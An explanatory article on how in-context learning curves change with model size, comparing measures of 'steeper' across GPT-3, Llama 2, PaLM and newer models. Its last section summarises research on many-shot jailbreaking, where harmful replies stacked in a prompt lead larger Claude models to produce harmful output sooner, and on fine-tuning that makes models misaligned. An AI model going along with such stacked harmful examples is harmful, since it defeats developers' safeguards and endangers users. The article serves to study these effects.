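# How in-context learning curves steepen with model size, and what they can forecast

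## What is an in-context learning curve, and what does "steeper" mean?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. In-context learning is the improvement in such a model's performance at a task when its prompt, the text it receives before it answers, contains examples of the task or other relevant material. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, don't change, so the improvement lasts only as long as that material remains in the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made the term familiar with OpenAI's GPT-3. An in-context learning curve plots performance on the vertical axis against the amount of material in the prompt on the horizontal axis. Several studies report that the curve is steeper for larger models, but whether that is true depends a good deal on what "steeper" means.

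### A rule shown once, four times and sixteen times

For example, a task might label words for living things "zib" and all other words "tol", a rule that no training text contains. The prompt lists the two labels, gives some examples, and ends with the word "pebble", which should be labeled "tol".

With only the example "heron: zib", the model has little evidence, and repeating that label is a fair guess. Suppose it gives "tol" a probability of 10%. Adding "kettle: tol", "moss: zib" and "anchor: tol" raises that to, say, 50%. The four examples fit the true rule, but they fit a division between natural and manufactured things equally well, and that division would make a pebble "zib". With sixteen examples, including "granite: tol" and "icicle: tol", the second rule no longer fits, and the probability rises to 90%. These figures are invented, but researchers have run similar experiments. *Larger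 language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) describes one that takes sentences labelled as negative or positive in feeling and replaces the two labels with "foo" and "bar".

The nonsense labels are meant to make the model learn from the examples. With ordinary labels, it can often answer from what it learned in training and use the examples only as a cue to which task it faces. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) cite experiments in which models stayed accurate even when the examples had random answers. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises an old one, and the term "in-context learning" covers both.

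Each worked example in the prompt is a shot. Brown and colleagues call a prompt with only an instruction zero-shot, a prompt with one example one-shot, and a prompt with as many examples as will fit few-shot, which for GPT-3 usually meant 10 to 100. The limit is the context window, the longest text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens. Much longer windows have since allowed many-shot prompting, with dozens to thousands of examples. The number of tokens per shot varies widely. A pair from the made-up rule takes up a handful, whereas 16 or 32 examples that include pictures can fill more than 100,000, according to *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026).

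### Loss

Most careful studies plot the negative log-likelihood, or loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to a chosen answer. It is measured in nats. In the pebble example, the probability rises from 10% to 50% to 90% as the shots go from one to four to sixteen, so the loss falls from 2.3 nats to 0.69 to about 0.1. The loss is zero if the model is certain of the chosen answer, and it has no upper limit.

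The logarithm turns ratios into differences, so a drop in loss of 0.69 nats always means that the probability has doubled, whether from 1% to 2% or from 45% to 90%. It also means that averaging losses can give a very different result from averaging probabilities. If a model assigns the right answer a probability of 90% on one question and 1% on another, its mean probability is about 45%, but its mean loss is 2.36 nats, which converts back to a probability of 9%. One badly missed question can therefore dominate a loss curve but barely show in a curve of mean probabilities. Researchers use both kinds of curve. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024), for instance, scores its fitted curves on raw probabilities.

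Accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, is easier to understand but distorts the learning curve more. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, notes that right-or-wrong scoring can turn a curve that declines steadily from the start into an S-shaped one. A model may therefore seem to learn nothing from its first examples and then improve abruptly, even though its underlying error shrinks smoothly.

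### Two kinds of curve

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways of measuring in-context learning. One puts the number of examples of a particular task on the horizontal axis, as with the pebble. The other uses ordinary documents, with no particular task, and plots the loss on each token against that token's position. Later tokens are easier to predict because the earlier text has already established the language, the subject and the names. Lampinen and colleagues would count all of this as in-context learning, because their definition covers any sequence in which earlier material lowers the loss on later material. Under that definition, lists of worked examples are a narrow special case.

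The curve over token positions doesn't depend on an experimenter's choice of tasks and labels, and it averages over an enormous amount of text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that, for a model of fixed size, the loss fell as a power law in position across a window of 1,024 tokens. They offered two possible reasons, long-range statistical patterns in language and something general about the models and their training. Olsson and colleagues concede that such a curve cannot isolate any one behaviour. It can help forecast whether a model will pick up the pebble rule, or a harmful habit, only to the extent that general skill at using context carries over to that case.

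Both curves differ from the learning curves of training because only the prompt changes along an in-context curve, while training changes the model. Novikov counts three kinds of training curve in machine learning alone, which track learning against the number of training examples, the number of training steps or the overall resources. He warns that a statement about a curve's shape is meaningless until someone specifies which variable the curve is plotted against.

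### The power law

The usual starting formula for both kinds of in-context curve is a power law with a constant added:

loss = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of shots or, for ordinary text, the token position. Arora and colleagues call the relation between examples and performance the "ICL curve". They take this formula from earlier work by Anil and colleagues and test it against alternatives.

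K is the floor, the loss that remains however many examples the prompt holds. Raising K lifts the whole plot by the same amount. C, the intercept, fixes the height of the curve at few shots: with one example the loss is C + K. (Some papers use "intercept" for the floor, which invites confusion.) Doubling C doubles the distance between curve and floor at every point. The exponent α determines how fast that distance closes, since each doubling of n multiplies it by 2^(−α). With α = 0.5, four times as many examples halve it. An invented curve with C = 2, α = 0.5 and K = 0.3 runs like this:

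| Shots | Loss above the floor (nats) | Total loss (nats) | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 | 10% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 27% |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 45% |
| 64 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 58% |
| 256 | 0.125 | 0.425 | 65% |

However long the prompt grows, this model will not pass 74%, the probability that corresponds to a loss of 0.3.

Researchers often plot these curves on log-log axes, where equal distances represent equal ratios. If K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives log(loss) = log C − α·log n, which is a straight line with slope −α. If K is above zero, the logarithm of the sum does not split into two terms, and the curve flattens as it nears the floor. For the curve in the table, the slope between 1 and 4 shots suggests an exponent of 0.41, and the slope between 64 and 256 shots suggests 0.19, although α is 0.5 throughout. An exponent estimated from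 the slope without first subtracting the floor is an apparent exponent. Two models with the same exponent but different floors will have different apparent exponents, which can be mistaken for a difference in learning speed.

The formula also gives an infinite loss at zero shots, which a variant called the bounded power law fixes. Neither can it describe performance that gets worse as examples are added, which sometimes happens. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, which tested models on 0 to 32 examples, two of the model lines did not improve steadily, possibly because very long prompts degrade performance. A good fit is also weak evidence about causes. Novikov derives the same power-law shape from three separate mechanisms and concludes that how a learner works cannot be inferred from the shape of its learning curve. Fitted values of C, α and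 K are therefore best treated as a summary of the measurements.

### Four meanings of "steeper"

The phrase goes back to Brown and colleagues, who described "steeper" in-context learning curves for the larger GPT-3 models on a task of removing stray symbols from words. They plotted accuracy, so "steeper" meant that accuracy rose more as examples were added. This is the most intuitive sense of the word, but it is also the one that depends most on starting accuracy, since a model that gets 90% right without examples can gain at most ten points. Stronger models can even gain less than weaker ones. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports that proprietary models gained less from examples than open-source ones, and attributes this to the stronger models' priors, the probabilities a model assigns before it is given any examples.

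"Steeper" can also mean a larger drop in nats, which depends on more than α. Under the power law, the loss falls by C·(n₁^(−α) − n₂^(−α)) between n₁ and n₂ shots. The floor cancels out but C does not, so if two curves have the same α, the one that starts higher above its floor falls further. Olsson and colleagues use a measure of this type for ordinary text, the difference between the loss at the 500th token and the loss at the 50th. After an early stage of training, this difference was nearly the same for a tiny two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters, even though large models predicted better than small ones at every position. By this measure, model size hardly steepens the curve.

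Others use "steeper" to mean a larger exponent. *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (2023) fits a power law plus a constant to loss against context length, and takes the higher exponents of its larger models as a sign that they use context more effectively. For its model with 70 billion parameters, doubling the context multiplies the loss above the constant by about 0.7, which implies an exponent of roughly 0.5. The exponent determines what share of the remaining reducible loss each doubling removes, so even a large exponent gives a small absolute improvement when little reducible loss remains.

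Finally, "steeper" can mean that a model needs fewer shots to reach a threshold, such as a given loss or success rate. Solving the power law for the number of shots at which the loss equals L gives n = (C/(L − K))^(1/α). The curve in the table reaches 0.8 nats at 16 shots and 0.55 at 64, and it never reaches 0.3. Because n depends on C and K as well as α, a model can need fewer shots without having a larger exponent. This is the most practical measure for anyone who wants to know how many examples it takes before a behaviour appears, though the answer depends on the threshold chosen.

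These measures can rank the same two models differently, so the claim that larger models have steeper curves is incomplete unless its author specifies the measure and the range of examples.

### Size, compute and model families

Model size is the number of parameters, or weights, in a model. Kaplan and colleagues leave out the parameters that encode only vocabulary and position, because the trends with size are cleaner without them. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which they estimate at about six per parameter per training token. A model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

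Size and compute usually rise together, because training a model ten times larger on the same amount of text takes ten times the compute. To isolate the effect of size, a comparison has to separate the two. Arora and colleagues did this with small models trained on artificial data. Their smallest model, with 8 million parameters, made 80 passes over the data, and their largest, with 114 million, made five, so both used about the same compute. The drawback is that the larger model saw each example fewer times. Researchers can rarely control training this way when they compare large commercial models.

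The next best option is to compare models within one family, which a developer builds to a common recipe in several sizes. The GPT-3 family has eight, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Models from different families may also differ in their training text, design, later tuning and the way they cut text into tokens. Differences in tokenisation alone can make a comparison of losses misleading. Kaplan and colleagues caution that the scale constants in their formulas depend on the vocabulary and tokenisation and have no fundamental meaning. The gap between proprietary and open-source models in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* may likewise owe as much to differences in training as to strength. Comparisons within a family are not perfectly controlled either, but far fewer things vary. In GPT-3, for example, OpenAI changed the learning rate and the batch size (the amount of text per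 training step) along with model size.

Measuring performance with few examples and small models takes little compute, while measuring it with thousands of examples and the largest models takes a lot. If the curve kept its shape across that range, a developer could estimate the larger-scale result from the smaller-scale one. Arora and colleagues want such estimates to help decide whether many-shot prompting is worth trying and how much fine-tuning to use against an unwanted behaviour. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) aims to predict performance from training compute and context together.

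## Do larger models learn faster from ordinary examples?

The claim that larger models learn faster from examples became widely known through one small task in the GPT-3 paper. Brown and colleagues took the 10,000 most frequent words of five to fourteen letters, inserted a random punctuation mark or space between the letters, and asked the models to restore the original. Given "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", a model should answer "succession". Ordinary text contains few words damaged in this way, so a model has probably had little practice at repairing them. The task is also harder than it looks because GPT-3 receives tokens, which average about 0.7 of a word, and has to work out the letters inside them.

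### Removing symbols from words

Brown and colleagues based their steeper curves on this task, with and without a sentence describing it. They also list the scores of all eight model sizes with one example and with 100. The table below shows the scores of the five largest models, and its last two columns are calculated from those scores.

| Parameters | Accuracy, 1 example | Accuracy, 100 examples | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
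|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 1.2% | 4.2% | 3.0 | 3% |
| 2.7 billion | 1.7% | 6.6% | 4.9 | 5% |
| 6.7 billion | 3.5% | 11.0% | 7.5 | 8% |
| 13 billion | 6.6% | 27.3% | 20.7 | 22% |
| 175 billion | 45.4% | 67.2% | 21.8 | 40% |

The gain between the first example and the hundredth grows with each step up in size from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, but is about 21 points for both the 13-billion and 175-billion models. The 175-billion model gains far more from the first example, which raises its score from 8% to 45%. The 13-billion model scores only 6.6% with one example, so that example can't have added more than 6.6 points.

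The last 99 examples quadruple the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy and multiply the largest model's by only 1.5, but they remove a much larger share of the largest model's errors. The data support "steeper" in the sense that accuracy rises more, mostly because of the very start of the curve, but they provide little evidence about an exponent.

All eight models trained on 300 billion tokens, so training compute rose along with size, and the comparison can't separate the two.

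### Averages over many tasks

One task is weak evidence, but Brown and colleagues also plotted the average of 42 benchmarks. Zero-shot accuracy rises steadily with model size, and few-shot accuracy rises faster, so the gap widens. They warn that this average is not a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself. It is also weak evidence about the shape of learning curves, because zero-shot and few-shot scores give only two points, and a power law with a floor has three unknowns. The widening gap therefore supports "steeper" only in the sense of a larger total gain in accuracy. It doesn't show whether that gain comes with the first example or the fiftieth. For some tasks, the researchers also chose the number of examples that scored best on separate data, which slightly favours the few-shot scores.

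SuperGLUE, a standard set of eight language-understanding tasks, gives a more controlled comparison because every model received 32 examples per task. The smallest model's average score rose from 40.6 without examples to 50.2 with them, and the largest model's rose from 58.2 to 73.2. The gain grew from 9.6 to 15 points, though unevenly, since the 2.7-billion-parameter model gained more than the 13-billion-parameter one.

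About six of the largest model's 15 points come from a single task, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Without examples, every model scored 0% on it, although guessing would give 50%, which suggests a problem with the form of their answers. With examples, the largest model scored 49.4%, no better than guessing. It evidently gained those six points by learning how to answer, without learning anything about word meanings. The smaller models presumably gained a similar amount from this task, so the difference between sizes remains.

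Something similar happened with LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. Brown and colleagues turned the few-shot version into a fill-in-the-blank exercise. Compared with zero-shot, this lowered the smallest model's score by about 20 points and raised the largest model's by about 10. With a single example, the new format lowered every model's score, perhaps because they need several examples to recognise the pattern. The large models were better at working out what the exercise required. This is a skill in using context, but a different one from learning a new rule.

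On some tasks, the smaller model gained more from examples. On TriviaQA, a quiz answered from memory, 64 examples took the 13-billion-parameter model from 41.8% to 57.5% and the 175-billion-parameter model from 64.3% to 71.2%. The smaller model gained more than twice as many points and removed a larger share of its errors, so a ceiling on accuracy does not fully explain the difference. The ceiling clearly matters in two-digit addition, where the smaller model went from 15.4% to 55.5% and the larger went from 76.9% to 100%. The smaller model had reached 73% with a single example, then got worse with more. On multiple-choice science questions, examples barely helped even the largest model.

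Brown and colleagues say that the trends with model size and the number of examples hold for most of the tasks they studied. Their scores support this, but they don't support a rule that applies to every task.

### Loss across token positions

Plotting loss against token position avoids both the ceiling and the question of answer format. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on windows of 1,024 tokens and found that loss improved steadily with model size at every position except the first, where there is no context to use. They also found that larger models improved more quickly over the early tokens, and took this as a sign that these models can detect patterns from less context.

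The height of the curve near its start depends on the training window as well as on model size. In a side experiment, even modestly sized models trained on windows of only eight tokens beat the largest models trained on 1,024-token windows on very early tokens, because they could devote all their capacity to those positions.

*Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* gives the clearest numbers. Researchers at Meta continued training the four sizes of Llama 2 on 400 billion more tokens, arranged in long sequences, and fitted each model's loss against context length c using the formula (α/c)^β + γ. In the notation of the power law above, β is the exponent, γ is the floor, and α^β is the intercept C. The exponents and floors below are their fitted values, while the intercept and the last column are calculated from the fit.

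| Parameters | Exponent | Intercept C (nats) | Floor (nats) | Fall in loss from 50 to 500 tokens (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.45 | 4.3 | 1.56 | 0.48 |
| 13 billion | 0.48 | 4.2 | 1.45 | 0.43 |
| 34 billion | 0.50 | 4.2 | 1.41 | 0.41 |
| 70 billion | 0.51 | 4.4 | 1.35 | 0.41 |

The exponent rises modestly with model size. Each doubling of the context removes about 27% of the loss above the floor for the 7-billion-parameter model and about 30% for a model ten times as large.

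Whether that counts as faster learning depends on the measure. By the fitted curves, the smallest model needs about 160 tokens of context to bring its loss down to 2 nats, while the largest needs about 40. But between 50 and 500 tokens, the largest model's loss falls slightly less than the smallest's.

### Equal gains between the 50th and the 500th token

The last column is nearly the same measure as the score that Olsson and colleagues found to be almost equal in small and large models. In their models the loss fell by about 0.4 nats, so the model gave the correct token about 1.5 times the probability. The Llama 2 curves show that the exponent can rise with model size while the score stays level, so their result doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that larger models make better use of context.

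By the 50th token, the fitted curve of the 70-billion-parameter model is 0.59 nats above its floor, and that of the 7-billion-parameter model is 0.74 nats above. Over the next 450 tokens, the larger model's curve closes 69% of its remaining gap and the smaller model's closes 65%, so both fall by about the same number of nats.

The same formula shows where the larger model gains its lead. The two curves are 0.14 nats apart at a context of one token, 0.38 at ten tokens, 0.35 at 50, and 0.29 at 500. The larger model pulls ahead within roughly the first ten tokens, then loses a little of that lead. A score that starts counting at the 50th token misses this early gain. Kaplan and colleagues saw the same quick early improvement in a different set of models, so it probably isn't an accident of the Llama 2 fit. However, a fitted curve is least trustworthy at its ends, and the two groups used different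 text and different tokens.

Olsson and colleagues doubt that equal gains in nats are equally hard to achieve. Early in training, a model can reduce its loss easily, for instance by memorising which word tends to follow which. What remains is harder to predict, so an improvement of 0.4 nats may be more difficult for a strong model than for a weak one. They call it a mystery that the strong model's greater skill and the greater difficulty of improving cancel out so exactly.

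One of their experiments suggests part of an answer. For most of the attention heads (the components that carry information between positions), disabling that head alone increased the measured in-context learning. Some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge or from the context. If damage to the model weakens its general knowledge, the context can improve its predictions more, and the score rises. A small model is similar because it has less general knowledge of the language at token 50, so the next 450 tokens can improve its predictions more. Any measure that subtracts late loss from early loss will therefore raise a weak model's score for predicting early tokens poorly.

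The difference in exponents also needs caution, because it rests on four models from one family whose training differed in more than size. The two smaller models trained on sequences of 32,768 tokens, and the two larger ones trained on sequences of 16,384 tokens with a lower learning rate. The exponent also depends on the formula. *Temporal Scaling Law for Large Language Models* (2024) found that loss falls with position in the same pattern in models of 9.8 million and 58 million parameters, but describes the fall with a hyperbolic formula instead of a power law. Changing the formula can shift some of the difference between two curves from the exponent to the floor, and the difference in exponents here is only 0.06.

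The shape of the curve also depends on the data. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) found that loss followed a power law plus a constant across the positions in a text and the frames of a video. In images, loss was highest at the first pixels and near the centre, a pattern that no power law in position can describe. The exponent for text therefore partly measures how text is organised. Comparing model sizes on the same text still isolates a difference between the models, but the exponent's value won't carry over to a list of worked examples.

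### Labels with no meaning, or the wrong one

Of the older studies that used worked examples, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* most directly tests whether large models learn more from the examples themselves, by changing their labels. The researchers, mostly at Google, used seven classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether two questions ask the same thing. They tested five model families: GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex from OpenAI, and PaLM and Flan-PaLM from Google. The PaLM models allow the cleanest comparison, because the versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters share their training data and procedure. OpenAI did not publish the sizes of its InstructGPT and Codex models, so the researchers assumed that the sizes increase in the order of the models' names.

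In the first experiment, the researchers put 16 examples per class in the prompt and reversed a growing share of the labels, marking positive reviews "negative" and vice versa. They scored the answers against the true labels. A model keeps its usual accuracy if it ignores the examples and drops below 50%, the chance level for two classes, if it follows them.

When every label was reversed, the accuracy of InstructGPT's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which is 27.5 points below guessing. If it had given the reversed labels as reliably as it had given the true ones, it would have scored 9.7%, so its accuracy fell by more than four-fifths of that full drop. PaLM fell to as low as 31%, or 19 points below guessing, while the accuracy of small models stayed roughly the same. Each accuracy is an average over several tasks with 100 questions each, so chance alone would move it by only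 about two points, far less than these drops.

This is surprising, because a larger model presumably has firmer knowledge of what "positive" means, so contrary examples should affect it less. Size alone doesn't explain the result. The accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, fell only to the level of guessing. So did that of Flan-PaLM, which is PaLM with further training on instructions, even at its largest size. The experiment also kept the number of examples fixed, so it shows how much a certain amount of contrary evidence changes a model's answers but doesn't trace a learning curve.

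The second experiment used the labels "foo" and "bar" and varied how many examples the prompt contained. In the three model families tested (GPT-3 without its largest model, Codex and PaLM), additional examples raised the accuracy of large models more than that of small ones. The advantage varied by task. On film reviews and several other tasks, even small models beat guessing with few examples. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter PaLM models were still near chance with eight examples per class, while the 540-billion-parameter model was well above it.

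The nonsense labels make this stronger evidence than the GPT-3 averages, but part of a large model's advantage might still come from recognising the task behind the labels. If it recognises that the inputs are film reviews, it only has to learn which label means praise, and a couple of examples are enough for that. A small model that doesn't recognise the task has to learn the rule from scratch. Either recognising the task or being better at learning rules would make the large model's accuracy rise faster, so only a test with an unfamiliar rule would show that it is better at learning rules.

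### Newer open models

Those measurements date from 2020 to 2024, and newer models have since replaced GPT-3, PaLM and Llama 2. The comparison is now easier to repeat because current open model families come in several sizes and take far longer prompts. The recent results support the claim less consistently than the older ones.

The most favourable evidence comes from *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, which tested models that take both pictures and text. It compares a size of about 4 billion parameters with one of about 30 billion in each of five families (three generations of Alibaba's Qwen, InternVL3.5 and Google's Gemma 4). On five tasks, with up to 32 examples and ten different selections of examples for each condition, the larger models gained more from added examples than the smaller ones did. The pattern is more credible because it appeared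 in models from three developers. With only two sizes per family, though, the comparison can show the direction of the effect but not whether the gain keeps growing with size or levels off somewhere between 4 and 30 billion parameters. Even the direction can depend on which two numbers of examples one compares, because the small Qwen2.5-VL model and the Qwen3.5 family improved unevenly.

*The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) tested more sizes and found no such order. It measured whether instruction-tuned models put their answers in an acceptable form, first without examples and then with three. Examples helped 12 of the 20 models. Within the Qwen family, the versions with 1.5, 3, 32 and 72 billion parameters improved, while those with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion did not. If size controlled the gain, the models that improved would all be at one end of the range. The paper suggests that differences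 in pretraining or instruction tuning may matter more. However, the improvements were small, and three examples of a simple answer format cover only the start of a learning curve. The results are good evidence against a smooth rule for every task, but they reveal little about how models learn difficult tasks.

*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) used far more examples than the GPT-3 tests and found that accuracy rose, peaked and then declined in all four small models it tested, which came from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families. It also compared a 7-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one, dividing each model's accuracy by its accuracy without examples. The larger model stayed ahead throughout, and by this measure its lead didn't come merely from starting higher. But its performance also dropped sharply beyond 900 examples. Part of what looks like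 faster learning in a long prompt may be slower deterioration, which a comparison that stops at 32 examples would not reveal.

Some learning curves seem specific to one model on one task. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) gave several models between 4 and 128 randomly chosen examples. On tasks with long, open-ended answers, more examples tended to help consistently, probably because each answer carries more information. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did much better than all the others with 4 examples and worse than all of them with 128. Other ways of choosing the examples gave the same result, and no other model showed this pattern. A size comparison that included this model on MNLI could make larger models seem to learn much faster or much more slowly, depending on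 whether it was the smaller or the larger model.

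## Do larger models also learn faster from harmful or false examples?

The examples in a prompt can teach things a developer doesn't want, such as an insulting tone or a false rule of physics. A model that learns better from useful examples might also pick these up faster, much as the largest models in Google's experiments were the ones that followed reversed labels. But larger models have also learned more facts, which can counteract a false example. The evidence supports different answers depending on whether the prompt contains many examples or a single false statement.

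### Harmful replies in the Claude 2.0 family

In the best-known measurement, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues compared models of several sizes from Anthropic's Claude 2.0 family. They increased the number of harmful replies in the prompt, measured the loss on a further harmful reply, and fitted a power law to each model's curve. The larger models tended to need fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful reply, and their curves had larger exponents.

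These models' curves were therefore steeper both by exponent and by the number of shots needed to reach a threshold. Even a modest difference in exponent matters over a long prompt. For example, halving the loss above the floor would take 32 times as many examples if the exponent were 0.2, but only about ten times as many if it were 0.3.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The plot labels five sizes from "tiny" to "huge" without giving parameter counts, so outsiders can't work out how quickly the exponent grows with size. Anil and colleagues say only that larger models learn faster "on many tasks", so there may be exceptions. They also state in the paper's checklist that they don't report error bars or statistical significance, because with a fixed computing budget they preferred to show a trend on several datasets rather than measure one precisely. That is reasonable for showing that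 the curves fall, but less so for ranking the exponents of five models, since small errors in each fit could change the order.

The paper refers readers to an appendix for results on insulting replies, but the section it cites instead plots answers to yes-or-no questions about psychopathic traits. Those answers come from an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters. In that family, a larger model could reach the same loss with fewer examples. This supports the claim about shots to threshold, but it doesn't replace a second comparison within the Claude 2.0 family.

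Part of the larger models' advantage may not come from learning from examples. A larger model predicts almost any text better, including harmful text, so its loss on a harmful reply may be lower even without any examples in the prompt. Comparing its losses on harmful and harmless replies to the same question would help separate general fluency from a change in behaviour.

All the Claude models had also gone through reinforcement learning after pretraining, and the same amount may affect some sizes more than others. Arora and colleagues found that larger toy models needed more fine-tuning before an unwanted task became unlikely. If the same holds for Claude, the larger models could reach a threshold sooner because training had suppressed their harmful replies less. However, this would explain a lower starting point better than a larger exponent.

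### A false rule with consistent examples

False examples are easier to study than harmful ones because each question has a right answer to check against. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) tested eight pretrained models on classification tasks and found that wrongly labelled examples consistently lowered accuracy. In GPT-J, one of these models, disabling all the layers after the 16th gave better answers than running the whole model. This suggests that the model computed something close to the right answer partway through, and that its later layers then moved the output towards the false examples.

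More recently, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,500 test questions for *When Context Misleads*, based on 700 false theories in physics, history and five other fields. In one question, a user claims that the net force on a moving object equals its mass times its final velocity, divided by the time taken. Three worked examples follow this rule. The model then has to calculate the actual average force on a 4 kg mass that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in three seconds. The false rule gives 24 newtons, while the correct calculation gives 8 because it uses the change in velocity.

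Their main score, the Reality Rate, is the number of answers that match the true rule divided by the number that match either the true rule or the false one. They describe an overall inverse-scaling trend, meaning that larger models perform worse. The score fell from 27.6% for the Qwen3 base model with 0.6 billion parameters to 24.1% for the one with 14 billion, while accuracy on a separate test of ordinary in-context learning rose from 45% to 72%. The table shows the three largest sizes, with the share of answers that match neither rule calculated from the other two shares.

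| Parameters | True answer | False rule's answer | Neither | Reality Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 20.6% | 53.9% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 8 billion | 23.1% | 60.7% | 16.2% | 27.5% |
| 14 billion | 19.3% | 60.7% | 20.1% | 24.1% |

The 4-billion and 8-billion models score about the same as the smallest one, so the trend comes almost entirely from a 3.4-point drop at the last step up in size. The 3,500 questions also come in groups of five that share a false theory, so they provide fewer than 3,500 independent tests. The share of all answers that followed the false rule rose between 4 and 8 billion parameters and then stopped rising. It is safer to conclude that the larger Qwen3 models became much better at learning from valid examples but no better at rejecting false ones.

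It's also debatable whether 24 is always a mistake. The question asks for the actual force, but it follows a user's theory and three exercises based on it. A base model is trained to continue text, so some of the "wrong" answers may be reasonable continuations of the exercise.

Reality Rates for the six newest models ranged from 14% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) to 55% (GPT-5.6 Sol), with Kimi K3 second highest at 45%. Each model comes from a different developer, so differences in training could easily outweigh any effect of size.

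Li and colleagues tested the link between learning skill and following false rules more directly, by changing how a single model was trained. They used symbol tuning, which trains a model on examples with arbitrary labels so that it relies more on the examples. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this raised the ordinary in-context learning score from 72% to 77% and cut the Reality Rate from 24% to 8%. Training on a mixture of cases where the demonstrated rule did and didn't apply raised both scores, to 78% and 37%. So improving how well a model learns from examples can make it easier to mislead, but doesn't always.

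Size might also matter more in models far larger than the Qwen3 ones, as it seems to when developers train a model on bad examples instead of putting them in its prompt. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports on 13 models fine-tuned on insecure code, which can cause harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects. This behaviour correlated with model size (r = 0.67), mainly because of models with more than 200 billion parameters, while the smallest models hardly changed. The paper also cites a comparison within the Qwen3 family, in which fine-tuning on medical data produced misaligned answers about 42% of the time in the 32-billion-parameter model and at most 9% of the time in the 8-billion one. These results don't measure in-context learning, but they show that a comparison of small models can miss an effect that is large in bigger ones.

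### A single false statement

*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that larger models are harder to mislead. It studies contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to favour a word simply because it has appeared in the prompt.

Their measure uses logits, the raw scores a model gives every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any token with an unchanged score by about 2.7. The researchers measured the logit a model gives "Munich" after "The capital of Germany is", then measured it again with the false sentence "The capital of Germany is Munich." placed in front. The increase is the pull of the false statement. They measured the pull of true statements and random words in the same way.

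They ran this test on questions about 47 kinds of fact, using seven sizes of Cerebras-GPT, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. For each type of text, they fitted a power law in model size, so the exponents in the table describe how the pull changes with the number of parameters. Unlike α, these exponents are unrelated to the number of examples.

| Text before the question | Pull at 111 million parameters | Pull at 13 billion parameters | Exponent |
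|---|---|---|---|
| False: "The capital of Germany is Munich." | 9.69 | 2.30 | −0.33 |
| True and related: "The capital of France is Paris." | 7.06 | 3.90 | −0.13 |
| True but irrelevant: "Dolphins are mammals." | 3.02 | 4.61 | +0.09 |
| Random word: "Telescope." | 0.82 | 1.97 | +0.22 |

A pull of 9.69 logits multiplies the false answer's odds against an unaffected word by about 16,000, while a pull of 2.30 multiplies them by ten. For random words, the factor instead rises from about 2.3 to 7. The Pythia family showed the same pattern from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, with exponents of −0.26 for false statements and +0.16 for random words.

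Kukreja and colleagues interpret this as two abilities that grow with model size: copying words from the prompt and filtering out content that conflicts with stored knowledge. A random word doesn't conflict with stored knowledge, so only the copying shows. This is plausible, but the researchers measured outputs and did not look for two separate mechanisms inside the models. The increase for random words is also harmless in practice. In the largest Cerebras model, the true answer still scored more than 8 logits above the random word.

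The fourfold drop for false statements overstates the gain in resistance, because about a third of it comes from the larger model already giving the false answer a higher logit before seeing the statement. For example, a model that has learned that Munich is a large German city has less room to raise Munich's logit.

The gap between the logits of the true and false answers is a better guide to the final answer. In the smallest Cerebras model, the false statement shifts this gap by 6.50 logits towards the false answer. The shift is 1.11 at 1.3 billion parameters and 1.07 at 13 billion, so by this measure the improvement stops at about a tenth of the largest size. The published gaps for Pythia keep shrinking up to 12 billion parameters, but they don't match the separate scores for true and false answers in the same table, so they are not conclusive evidence that the improvement continues.

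Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, reached a similar overall result with a wider range of models. They gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" and recorded whether each model answered from memory or from the prompt. The share of answers from memory tended to rise with model size (rank correlation 0.53).

Some of this difference comes from how much the models know. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name any of the book authors in the test even without a false statement, so they had no remembered answer to give. The capitals are a fairer test because most models with at least 1.4 billion parameters knew them.

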